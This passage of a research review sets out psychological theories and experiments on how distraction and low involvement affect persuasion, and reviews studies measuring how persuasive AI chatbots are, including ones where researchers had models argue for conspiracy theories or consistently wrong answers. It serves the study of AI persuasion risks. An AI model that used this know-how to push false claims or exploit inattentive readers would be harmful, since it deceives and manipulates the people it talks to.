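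On a scale from −4 to 4, undistracted students rated the exams at 0.71 when the expert supported them and −0.74 when the non-expert did. Among distracted students, the ratings were 0.13 and 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. Distraction therefore removed the advantage of expertise, even though expertise is a standard example of a cue. In a further experiment, the researchers cut the CV to two sentences in some conditions. Distraction reliably weakened the effect of expertise only when the CV was long.

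The non-expert did better when students were distracted, going from −0.74 to 0.87. Presumably, students who read his CV properly saw a reason to doubt him that distracted students missed. Similarly, a long notice explaining that a company sponsors an AI's recommendations might protect only the people who read it. The participants were all students judging a single proposal, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people or topics.

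Petty and colleagues published a comment on the article, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered it and several others in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). The ELM can be defended using its original definitions. Petty and Cacioppo defined a cue as something that can change an attitude without the person having to process the arguments, and an argument as any information that helps a person judge the merits of a position. A detailed CV that students study carefully could therefore be an argument, even though it describes the source. Petty and Briñol likewise explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that any feature of the source, message, audience or setting can influence attitudes through any of the theory's main processes.

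This defence makes the ELM compatible with the CV experiments, but it also makes it harder to predict whether a feature will act as a cue. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of the theories, sides with the ELM and concludes that separating the two processes helps to explain when and how attitudes change. For inattentive audiences, the dispute matters most for short arguments. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, the opening line of a search summary could persuade a distracted reader as an argument, without help from the logo, as long as it is short and easy to understand.

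### Receiving a message and accepting it

Both the ELM and Chaiken's model mostly concern people who have already encountered a message. Zaller's two steps, reception and acceptance, also allow for people who never take it in. He drew on work by the psychologist William McGuire in the 1960s and developed the idea in his 1992 book on public opinion. In symbols:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given that the message was received)

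The two probabilities can move in opposite directions. Zaller focused mainly on political awareness, meaning how closely people follow politics. Aware people receive more messages, but they also know more about how each message relates to their values, so they are better at rejecting messages that conflict with those values. A voter who recognises a tariff plan as the other party's idea may dismiss it, while a voter who doesn't follow politics has no such reason to object.

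In an example with invented numbers, the people in the middle change most. The last two columns show what happens when the same message becomes very hard to miss.

| Attention to politics | Receive | Accept if received | Change | Receive, if hard to miss | Change, if hard to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

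With ordinary messages, moderately attentive people are persuaded most, because the least attentive receive very little and the most attentive reject what they receive. When a message is hard to miss, the least attentive are persuaded most, because they accept most of what they receive. In Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, this happens when the flow of information is very intense, as in a presidential election. A very simple message could have the same effect, because it takes little effort to receive.

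In this example, the least attentive people are 1.6 times as likely as the moderately attentive to accept the message once they receive it (0.8 ÷ 0.5), so they change more than the moderately attentive if they receive it more than 62.5% as often (1 ÷ 1.6). They receive an ordinary message only 20% as often, and a hard-to-miss one 89% as often. An AI summary at the top of a search page might reach enough of them to pass that threshold, but a campaign chatbot that people have to choose to talk to probably wouldn't.

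The peak can also move towards the most attentive people. If a message doesn't conflict with anyone's values, people who know more have no special reason to reject it. If everyone who took in the ordinary message had an 80% chance of accepting it, it would persuade 8% of the least attentive group, 40% of the middle group and 72% of the most attentive.

Under the model, if a test forces everyone to read the message, reception is close to 1 in all three groups, so the shares who change are just the acceptance rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Uninterested people would then appear the easiest to persuade, even though hardly any of them would have received the message at home. Adding more of them to an ordinary evaluation could therefore make its results less realistic. This assumes that making them read doesn't also make them more critical.

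Real elections don't always fit the theory. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on Canada's 1988 election, which was mainly about a free trade agreement with the United States. Using a survey of 3,609 voters, they counted people as having received the parties' messages if they knew where the parties stood on ties with the US. By this measure, 65% of the most politically aware third had received the messages, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The least aware would therefore have to be more than twice as likely to accept a message they received to change their views more than the most aware.

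But the second step did not work as Zaller predicted. Among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely than the less aware to form an opinion that fitted their existing values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a fierce campaign, anyone who receives a message can tell how it relates to their values. They also complain that Zaller's terms are loose enough to explain almost any result, because researchers can revise how intense they think a campaign was after seeing the outcome. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still defends the core of the model but accepts evidence that voters often repeat their party's opinions without giving them much weight when they vote.

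Acceptance might even be much the same for everyone. Coppock (2016) ran 20 survey experiments in which people's views shifted slightly in the direction of the information they received, whatever their background or initial beliefs. If that also holds whatever their interest in politics, uninterested people will shift about as much as others for each message they receive, but less overall because they receive fewer messages.

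Zaller treats political awareness as a lasting characteristic, so his predictions don't automatically apply to people who are temporarily distracted. A politically knowledgeable person who half hears a radio advert still knows which party it favours. She may take in less of the advert than usual but be no more likely to accept what she hears.

### Learning without involvement

The theory most favourable to the claim that evaluations miss inattentive people comes from advertising research. In *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman (1965) asked why television advertising seemed to work when people rarely felt that an advert had persuaded them and much of what they saw was trivial. He concluded that researchers were looking for the wrong kind of effect.

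Krugman defines involvement as the number of conscious connections per minute that viewers make between their own lives and what they are watching. This differs from attention, because someone can watch an advert with full attention and make no such connections. Involved viewers resist a claim moments after taking it in, but he suggests that uninvolved viewers may not resist at all, because they feel no need to defend anything.

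Over many repetitions, viewers learn a small piece of information, forget it, and learn it again a little better. The adverts can change what comes to mind first about a product, even if they don't change what viewers believe about it. For example, people who thought of a car mainly as reliable can come to think of it mainly as modern, while considering it no less reliable. This affects which car they choose in the showroom, but their stated attitude may change only after they have bought it.

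If the man at the stove looks up the sweetener every few weeks and the summary always starts with possible harms, he may never believe it is dangerous, but he might think of the harms first when he sees it in a shop and buy something else. A survey that asked whether the sweetener was safe would find no change in his opinion.

If Krugman is right, a typical evaluation could miss this influence because it delivers the message once, measures opinions instead of choices, and makes people think about the subject. In 1965 he criticised advertising researchers who questioned captive audiences, because their questionnaires and procedures might create the involvement the researchers assumed. The same criticism applies to AI studies that have participants write about a policy before discussing it.

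But his evidence was indirect. He relied partly on the finding that people best remember the first and last adverts in a series, much as they do with nonsense syllables, which suggested to him that they learn both without involvement. He admitted that no significant body of research linked advertising to attitudes and attitudes to sales. Greenwald and Leavitt (1984), who divide audience involvement into four levels, credit his article with starting much of the later work on the subject, but that influence doesn't show he was right about the size of the effect.

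The ELM also allows for weak cues that work through repetition, so it is partly compatible with Krugman's account. The main difference is that Krugman expects behaviour to change before attitudes do. His theory is harder to test because finding no change in opinions doesn't count against it, so researchers have to observe what people choose.

### Predictions that experiments can test

| Idea | Experiment | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
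|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive people are easier to influence in general | Give distracted and undistracted people the same messages, some strong and some weak | Distraction increases the effect of both | Distraction reduces the effect of strong messages |
| ELM | The same experiment | Distraction helps weak arguments and hurts strong ones | Distraction changes the effect of both in the same direction |
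| Cues and arguments are one kind of evidence | Vary the length of cues and arguments separately, and distract half the participants | Distraction weakens whatever is long | Distraction weakens short arguments but not equally short cues |
| Reception and acceptance | Let people ignore a message that conflicts with their values, and vary how hard it is to miss | Moderately attentive people change most, unless the message is very hard to miss | The most attentive always change most |
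| Equal acceptance | Make sure that interested and uninterested people all receive the message | Both groups move about equally | One group moves much more |
| Learning without involvement | Repeat a brief message in the background for weeks, then offer a choice before asking for opinions | Choices change even if opinions don't | Choices stay the same after many repetitions |

If distraction weakens a strong message, researchers also need to find out whether people missed the arguments or took them in without thinking about them. Petty and Cacioppo hold that someone can understand and remember a message without elaborating on it. A memory test can help separate the two explanations. If distracted participants remember as much as the others but respond less to the quality of the arguments, they probably didn't think about them enough. If the effect shrinks only among people who remember less,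 those people more likely never took the message in.

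## Laboratory experiments that distract people from a message

Psychologists have been distracting people from persuasive messages since the 1960s, and in the best-known early study the distraction made the message more effective. Festinger and Maccoby (1964) had American college students listen to a professor's speech against fraternities, the social clubs that some of them belonged to. One group watched a film of the professor speaking. Another heard the same speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, an entertaining but unrelated short film. Fraternity members who watched the unrelated film turned against fraternities more than members who watched the professor. Among students who weren't members, the film made no difference.

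Festinger and Maccoby thought that fraternity members would normally have argued with the professor in their heads, but that the film kept them too busy to do it. Osterhouse and Brock (1970) found something similar when they flashed lights at people who were receiving a message they disagreed with. With the lights flashing, people came up with fewer objections and moved further towards the message's position, according to Stiff and Mongeau's (2016) textbook chapter *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*.

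### Distraction interrupts agreement too

If distraction only prevented objections, it would make any message that people were inclined to resist more persuasive. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tested this by varying the quality of the arguments. Students listened to a case for raising their tuition fees by 20%, which few of them probably wanted. Meanwhile, they had to write down which quarter of a screen an X flashed in. The X appeared 4, 12 or 20 times a minute, or not at all, depending on the group.

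The more often the X appeared, the more students agreed when the arguments were weak and the less they agreed when the arguments were strong. In the thoughts they listed afterwards, distracted students had fewer objections to the weak arguments and fewer favourable thoughts about the strong ones, which may explain the difference. A second experiment, with a proposal to halve tuition fees, found the same pattern.

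These results are also evidence against a rival explanation, that people who struggle to follow a message agree with it to justify the effort. If that were true, distraction should have increased agreement with strong arguments too. Petty, Wells and Brock concluded that distraction interrupts whatever thoughts a message would have provoked. Distraction therefore helps a persuader only if most of those thoughts would have been objections.

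A short interruption may work differently from continuous distraction. Kupor and Tormala (2015) ran five studies using interruptions such as a stranger asking the speaker for directions, or a video pausing as if it were loading. Interrupted people had more favourable thoughts about the message and were more willing to act on it. Kupor and Tormala believe the pause made people curious about the rest. Stiff and Mongeau point out that it could also have interfered with people's objections. The people in these studies went back to the message after the interruption, but someone who glances at a search summary while cooking may not.

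### Making people care less

Flashing lights reduce people's ability to think about a message. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, instead reduced their motivation to think about it. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering changes to university policy, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of recorded proposals. Each student then heard a man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half the students believed the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and the others believed it would come in ten years.

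Some participants heard eight strong arguments for comprehensive exams, including evidence that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. Others heard eight weak arguments, including one that a friend of the author had taken a comprehensive exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers attributed the proposal either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school.

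The table shows how favourable each group was to the exams compared with 18 students who had heard no message. The units are roughly standard deviations (SD).

| Message | Exams might start next year | Exams might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | +0.82 | +0.58 |
| Strong arguments, high school class | +0.79 | +0.06 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.20 | +0.43 |
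| Weak arguments, high school class | −0.40 | −0.46 |

Among students who expected to take the exam, arguments from the expert commission were only about 0.1 SD more persuasive than arguments from the high school class, averaged over the strong and weak sets. Among those who expected to have graduated long before the exam, the difference was 0.7 SD. The gap between strong and weak arguments was 1.1 SD in the first group and 0.3 SD in the second, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance.

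Weak arguments from an expert source moved uninterested students 0.43 SD towards the proposal and interested students 0.20 SD away from it, so testing only interested students would have made the message look harmless. But each group had only about 18 students, and the difference between these two groups was not statistically reliable. Only two groups in the experiment moved reliably further than students who heard no message, and both were interested students who heard strong arguments. Averaged over all four messages, interested students moved 0.25 SD and uninterested students 0.15 SD, so uninterested students were no easier to persuade in general, though different messages worked on them.

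Students could recall about four of the eight strong arguments and three of the weak ones, whether or not the exam would affect them. The uninterested students had apparently taken in the arguments without weighing them, which requires more attention than scrolling past a post.

The same pattern appeared with adverts. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) showed undergraduates a magazine advert in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product. The choice of endorser affected students' attitudes to the product more when they had little interest in it, and the quality of the arguments affected those attitudes more when students were very interested.

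### Counting arguments

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) returned to the exam proposal and gave students either three arguments or nine. Students who would not have to take the exam were more favourable after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. One weak argument was that examining graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Among students who would have to take the exam, adding strong arguments increased support for the proposal and adding weak ones reduced it.

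If the same holds for chatbots, a long list of poor claims could persuade people who aren't thinking hard and still fail to persuade participants in an evaluation. But other experiments on the number of arguments are less clear. In Chaiken's 1980 study, the difference between two arguments and six mattered more to people with more at stake, who may have been responding to the content of the extra arguments or just to their number. Another study from the 1980s, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, made students care by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. It compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect of the number of arguments or of how much students cared.

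*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* argues that Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments differ both in how well they support their claims and in how desirable the claimed results are. A student may be unmoved by the friend with the academic job because one case proves little, or because an academic job doesn't appeal to them. If the second reason was the main one, the experiments show that uninterested people are less put off by unattractive benefits, and tell us less about whether such people fall for bad reasoning.

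### What happens on average

Buller (1986) combined the results of 38 distraction studies. Distractions unrelated to the message, such as flashing lights, generally reduced attitude change because people understood less of what they heard. The effect was moderate at best. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction works by preventing objections, but suspected that the studies had measured counterarguing too poorly to test the idea fairly.

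Distractions that come from the speaker, such as standing too close or using unusually intense language, had a different effect because they draw attention to the speaker. Stiff and Mongeau report that Buller's average correlation between this kind of distraction and attitude change was 0.15 for credible speakers and −0.10 for speakers who lacked credibility. That is equivalent to about 0.3 SD more persuasion for credible speakers and 0.2 SD less for the others.

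If distraction helps weak messages and harms strong ones, an average over studies that mostly used strong messages will make it look harmful to persuasion. That average is still relevant to AI, since people who build a persuasive chatbot also try to give it good arguments. In a 2015 meta-analysis of experiments that varied argument quality, Christopher Carpenter found that quality made more difference when people were willing and able to think about the message, as the ELM predicts.

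Newer studies use ordinary multitasking instead of the flashing lights. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 2012 study by Jeong and Hwang in which multitasking, such as browsing the internet while watching television, reduced both comprehension and counterarguing. These two effects should move attitudes in opposite directions. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Jeong and Hwang found that multitasking worsened comprehension and memory but made attitudes more favourable to the message. Segijn and Eisend's 2019 meta-analysis also found that people remembered adverts less well when using more than one screen.

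Distracted people understood less in both Buller's analysis and Jeong and Hwang's, but they were harder to persuade in the first and easier to persuade in the second. The type of message may explain part of the difference, because someone can miss most of a television advert and still get its point, which is harder with a speech about university policy. Poor memory for a message also doesn't prove that it had no influence. Even in the 1981 exam experiment, where everyone listened, the number of arguments students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed (correlations of 0.05 for strong arguments and −0.09 for weak ones).

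### A failed replication and the reply

Some people enjoy thinking hard more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) found that the strength of an argument mattered more to students who scored high on this trait. This became one of the standard results supporting the ELM, and a large group of laboratories later tried to repeat it.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) reports the replication attempt. The 2,365 people tested in laboratories found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, and argument quality accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers. But this difference was not reliably larger among people who enjoyed thinking. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed on its page *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*.

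Petty and Cacioppo objected that the replication had made the result harder to find by changing the method, for example by using shorter messages and a shorter questionnaire to measure need for cognition. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested the objection by running both versions. The original pattern appeared with their revised method but not with the Many Labs 3 method.

*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) calls this exchange a model of scientific criticism and reports a further test with 1,219 participants in nine locations. The revised method reproduced the original pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had found. It was not reliably larger than the effect with the Many Labs 3 method, so it remains unclear whether the changes in method caused the first failure to replicate.

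The dispute is about a lasting trait, so it doesn't directly undermine the experiments that distracted people or changed how much an issue affected them, but it is a reason to doubt the size of their effects. The 1981 experiment divided 145 students among eight conditions, and small studies tend to exaggerate effects when researchers mostly publish the successful ones. The 0.7 SD advantage of an expert source among uninterested students could be much smaller in a larger sample.

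### Influence that needs little scrutiny

All these experiments used messages that contained arguments. People can also come to like something just because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) flashed irregular shapes too briefly for people to recognise them later, but people still tended to prefer the shapes they had been shown. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* notes that such cases contain no arguments for people to scrutinise.

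Bornstein (1989) combined 208 mere exposure experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26, or about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger for very brief exposures than for longer ones, so close attention seems to weaken it. A later meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking rises over the first exposures and then falls. Most of this research measured how much people liked shapes, pictures or unfamiliar words. People can easily form an opinion about a shape if they don't have one yet, but most already have some reaction to a political party.

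Repetition also makes statements seem more true. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated this effect at 0.39 SD when comparing the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.49 SD when comparing repeated statements with new ones. Repetition is one of the more plausible sources of influence that a single-conversation test would miss.

Lower attention can strengthen or weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Hawkins and Hoch (1992) found that repetition raised belief more when people had not evaluated the claims the first time they read them. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found that asking people to judge accuracy at the first reading prevented the effect when they knew enough to recognise the false claims. But Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) found that an ongoing second task could reduce the effect. For repetition to raise belief, people may need to take in a claim well enough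 for it to feel familiar later, without stopping to ask whether it is true. Similarly, repeating even a weak argument can make it more persuasive if people think about it little, but careful thought removes this benefit.

Daniel Gilbert proposed a more direct reason to worry about distraction. Drawing on Spinoza, he argued that people at first believe any statement they understand, and need a further step to reject it. Interrupting that step should therefore leave them believing a false statement, even if they have already been told it is false.

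Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this by teaching people invented definitions of supposedly Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star". After each definition, the screen showed whether it was true or false. Sometimes a tone then sounded and people had to press a button. Later, people correctly identified 55% of the false definitions without an interruption, but only 35% with one. Interruption made no real difference to how often they identified the true definitions (55% without it, 58% with it).

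In a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, people read crime reports in which red text marked false statements, then recommended a prison sentence. Undistracted readers recommended 7.0 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.0 years when they made it sound less serious. For readers who also had to watch for a particular digit, the recommendations were 11.2 and 5.8 years. The false statements had about five times as much influence on distracted readers. This is a bad sign for warning labels on AI output, which also depend on people taking in both the claim and the correction.

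Later studies found that whether distraction leads people to believe false statements depends on the statement and on what they already know. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found no bias towards belief for statements that tell you something useful when you learn they're false. For example, learning that it's false that a shop is open tells you that it's closed, whereas learning that a monishna isn't a star tells you almost nothing about what it is. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people could reject false claims while doing another task if they already knew enough about the subject. Distraction is therefore most likely to leave people believing something false when they know nothing that contradicts it. A distracted reader would probably reject a claim that sugar is salty, but may not reject a false claim about a sweetener they know nothing about.

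Carpenter tested a related theory of persuasion, also named after Spinoza, on 360 people. Some formed an opinion while they took in a message, and others formed one afterwards, from memory. Those who waited agreed with the message more, which fits the idea that people who don't judge a message as they read are easier to persuade. But argument strength still affected their agreement, contrary to the theory's prediction.

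### How well these results apply outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments couldn't easily escape the message, even when they were distracted. In the exam experiment, students sat in separate cubicles while the proposal played through headphones, and the speech also played throughout for the students watching for an X. The distraction therefore reduced how much people thought about the message far more than it reduced their chance of receiving it. A person who can look away or close the page may never take in the expert's name, let alone the arguments, so these experiments are more informative about people who are partly listening than about those who barely listen at all.

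Most participants were also university students, often taking part for course credit. They are used to hearing and judging arguments, which may make them more responsive to argument quality than other people. The topics were mostly new to them. Few students probably had firm opinions about comprehensive exams before the experiment, so they had little to draw on except the message and its source.

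Prior knowledge can change the results. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes earlier research in which people who could recall relevant information evaluated a message critically and changed their attitudes little, while people who could recall less relied on cues and changed more. In one experiment in the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, the usual link between personal relevance and argument quality appeared only among people who said they knew little about the topic. The laboratory results may therefore apply better to messages about an obscure food additive than to messages about a party that someone has voted for all their life.

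Researchers also usually measured attitudes within minutes of the message, before any shift had time to fade. Studies with delayed measurements suggest that this overstates how much messages influence inattentive people. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined studies of messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an unreliable source. Under some conditions, people became more persuaded over time because they remembered the arguments better than the reason to doubt them. This increase was stronger among people who were more able or more motivated to think about the message.

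## Whether people weigh what an AI tells them

People in a paid study can read every word an AI writes without weighing any of it. In the 1981 exam experiment, students with nothing at stake remembered the arguments about as well as students with something at stake, but the source of the arguments swayed the first group more. Participants in AI evaluations probably read this way to some extent, so the evaluations probably already capture some of the influence that critics think they miss. Participants seldom spot false claims and argue back less than they could, though it is much less clear that they respond to superficial cues.

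### More claims, more persuasion

In one condition of their comparison between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write like an elite debater, with replies of about 55 words sent after about 92 seconds. This cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and made it 4.2 percentage points less persuasive on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. The conversations had as many turns as before, so people weren't just leaving sooner.

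Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100, and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also enjoyed the chat less and felt less understood by the AI, but these ratings fell only about half as much, and they found the AI more human-like. The limits therefore seem to have weakened the AI mainly by reducing the information it gave people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. They fitted the effect to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Both percentages describe group averages, so they don't show how well the number of claims predicts how far individual people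 moved.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they then made about 4.6 per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. The debaters must have made better claims or persuaded people in other ways too.

### Missing false claims is not the same as reading carelessly

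Participants barely noticed when persuaders made false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

Careful readers might be persuaded by false claims as easily as careless ones. Someone who closely reads a claim that a scheme cut hospital waiting times by 14% still can't check the number during the chat. A false claim can also be a strong argument in the ELM's sense, so people can think hard about one and still be persuaded by it.

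Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with an AI. In the first of four experiments, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger than those against it. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check whether claims are true during a conversation.

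Their participants did care what the AI told them, however. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its average effect in favour of conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy, but even when it did, its effect was only 64% as large as before. The average number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 to 12.0 across both sides of the argument. If people had responded only to the number of claims, the effect should have stayed about the same. They apparently found the true claims a weaker case for a false theory, even though they couldn't tell which claims were true. This evidence is only suggestive, because the average could hide a larger drop in the claims supporting the conspiracy.

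People are also poor at judging whether to trust an AI when they get no feedback on its accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, hard enough that students in a pilot got 47% right, slightly below chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%.

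In one of these experiments, some people saw only a hint stating which answer the assistant considered correct, with no arguments. The hint was much less persuasive than a conversation. If people had simply been deferring to the AI, the hint should have worked about as well. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, were best at resisting persuasion. This suggests that harder thinking offers some protection, but these people may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about physics.

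### Three reasons why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim might add a little to the total effect. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or the number of arguments might act as a peripheral cue to the strength of the case.

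Whether skimming reduces the effect depends on which explanation is right. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a given reader. Someone who reads 12 claims then has a 46% chance of being convinced, and someone who reads 37 has an 85% chance, but a skimmer who takes in only nine of the 37 has a 37% chance. Skimming would also reduce the effect if each claim persuaded the reader a little. But if readers treat the number of claims as a cue, a skimmer only needs to see that the answer is long and full of figures, so the effect could persist or even grow.

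The data can't separate these explanations because all three predict that more claims will be associated with more persuasion. The researchers counted claims after the conversations rather than assigning some people to receive more of them. The one limit they did assign changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. They also didn't vary how closely people read, or the quality of the claims separately from their number. Participants' ratings of argument strength don't help either, because someone who had only noticed a long list might also call the arguments strong.

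### How long the effects last

According to the ELM, attitudes formed with little thought should fade sooner, so a follow-up survey might show how people were persuaded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%.

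Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections than the humans' short, slow ones did. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster, and it didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that people think less about what an AI tells them than about what a human tells them. But they may not think very hard about either, since both effects mostly disappeared and there was no comparison group known to have thought carefully.

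The comparison is also imprecise. Within the margins of error, humans may have kept between none and about a quarter of their effect, and the AI between 3% and about a quarter. The AI was still reliably more persuasive than humans at the follow-up, by 1.5 percentage points, but that doesn't show that its effect faded more slowly. Fading alone doesn't show that people thought little, because people also forget good arguments and hear new ones. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o had lost about 60% of their effect after one month.

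The follow-up is more useful for ruling out carelessness. If participants had clicked at random, or only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, the AI's effect probably wouldn't have shown up months later.

### Conversations meant to make people think

Researchers can also try to make people think more and see whether they are persuaded more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against Americans' views on immigration or on teachers' political opinions in the classroom. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

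Argyle and colleagues expected the conversations to be more persuasive than the messages because taking part should make people engage more with the arguments. But both generally moved attitudes by about the same amount, 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and motivational interviewing was often the least effective. The two experiments had 3,681 participants in total, enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points.

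A format designed to encourage thought made no clear difference to persuasion. This could mean that people weren't persuaded by thinking about the arguments, but the ELM doesn't predict that more thought always produces more persuasion. Everyone in these experiments received arguments against their own position, so extra thought could have led to more objections as well as more agreement. A conversation also doesn't guarantee thought, because people can reply without considering the arguments.

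In the *Science* study, by contrast, conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single message. They were also longer than those in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, which took a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same in every format. The longer conversations may therefore have persuaded more because they contained more information, whether or not people thought harder about it. That would also explain why motivational interviewing, in which GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments, did poorly.

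### Arguing back

Whether people argue back is more direct evidence of how they process a message. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

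If so, people can give an AI their full attention and still not resist what it tells them. Festinger and Maccoby used an unrelated film to keep fraternity members from objecting to a speech, and here people's belief that they were dealing with a machine had a similar effect. Ordinary evaluations in which people know they are talking to an AI would already include this influence.

Other experiments do not find the same advantage for AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that the AI challenging their unfounded beliefs was an expert. Of those whose comments indicated whether they thought it was a human or an AI, most thought it was a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did something similar with conspiracy theories about COVID-19.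 Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans the same written message, labeled as coming from an AI, labeled as coming from a human expert, or unlabeled.

A warning about the AI's aims gives people a reason to resist. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, one group saw only a label identifying the chatbot as AI, while another also saw its instructions, including the position it would argue for. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a more general warning that people can prompt a language model to persuade or to present information selectively. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that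 tax cuts pay for themselves, after telling some Americans that it was biased against their party.

| Experiment | What participants learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Partner is an AI, compared with a human | More persuasion |
| Boissin and colleagues | Partner is an AI, compared with an expert | No reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Partner is an AI, compared with a human | Belief fell by 7 points instead of 13 |
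| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No reliable difference from a human label (−1.0 pp) or no label (+0.1 pp) |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency* | Chatbot is an AI | 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency* | Chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 without a disclosure |
| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* | AI can be prompted to persuade | 48% less persuasion |
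| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against the participant's party | 28% less persuasion with the stronger warning |

Telling people that the source is an AI has no consistent effect. If participants were relying mainly on who was speaking, changing only the label should have made a clear difference each time. In the chatbot experiment, the AI label could hardly have mattered, because at least 98% of participants already knew what they were talking to. The results of Ballot and colleagues are the main exception, but they found no reliable difference in counterarguing between the two labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people discussing their health may use the source as extra evidence, which would be a sign of more thought.

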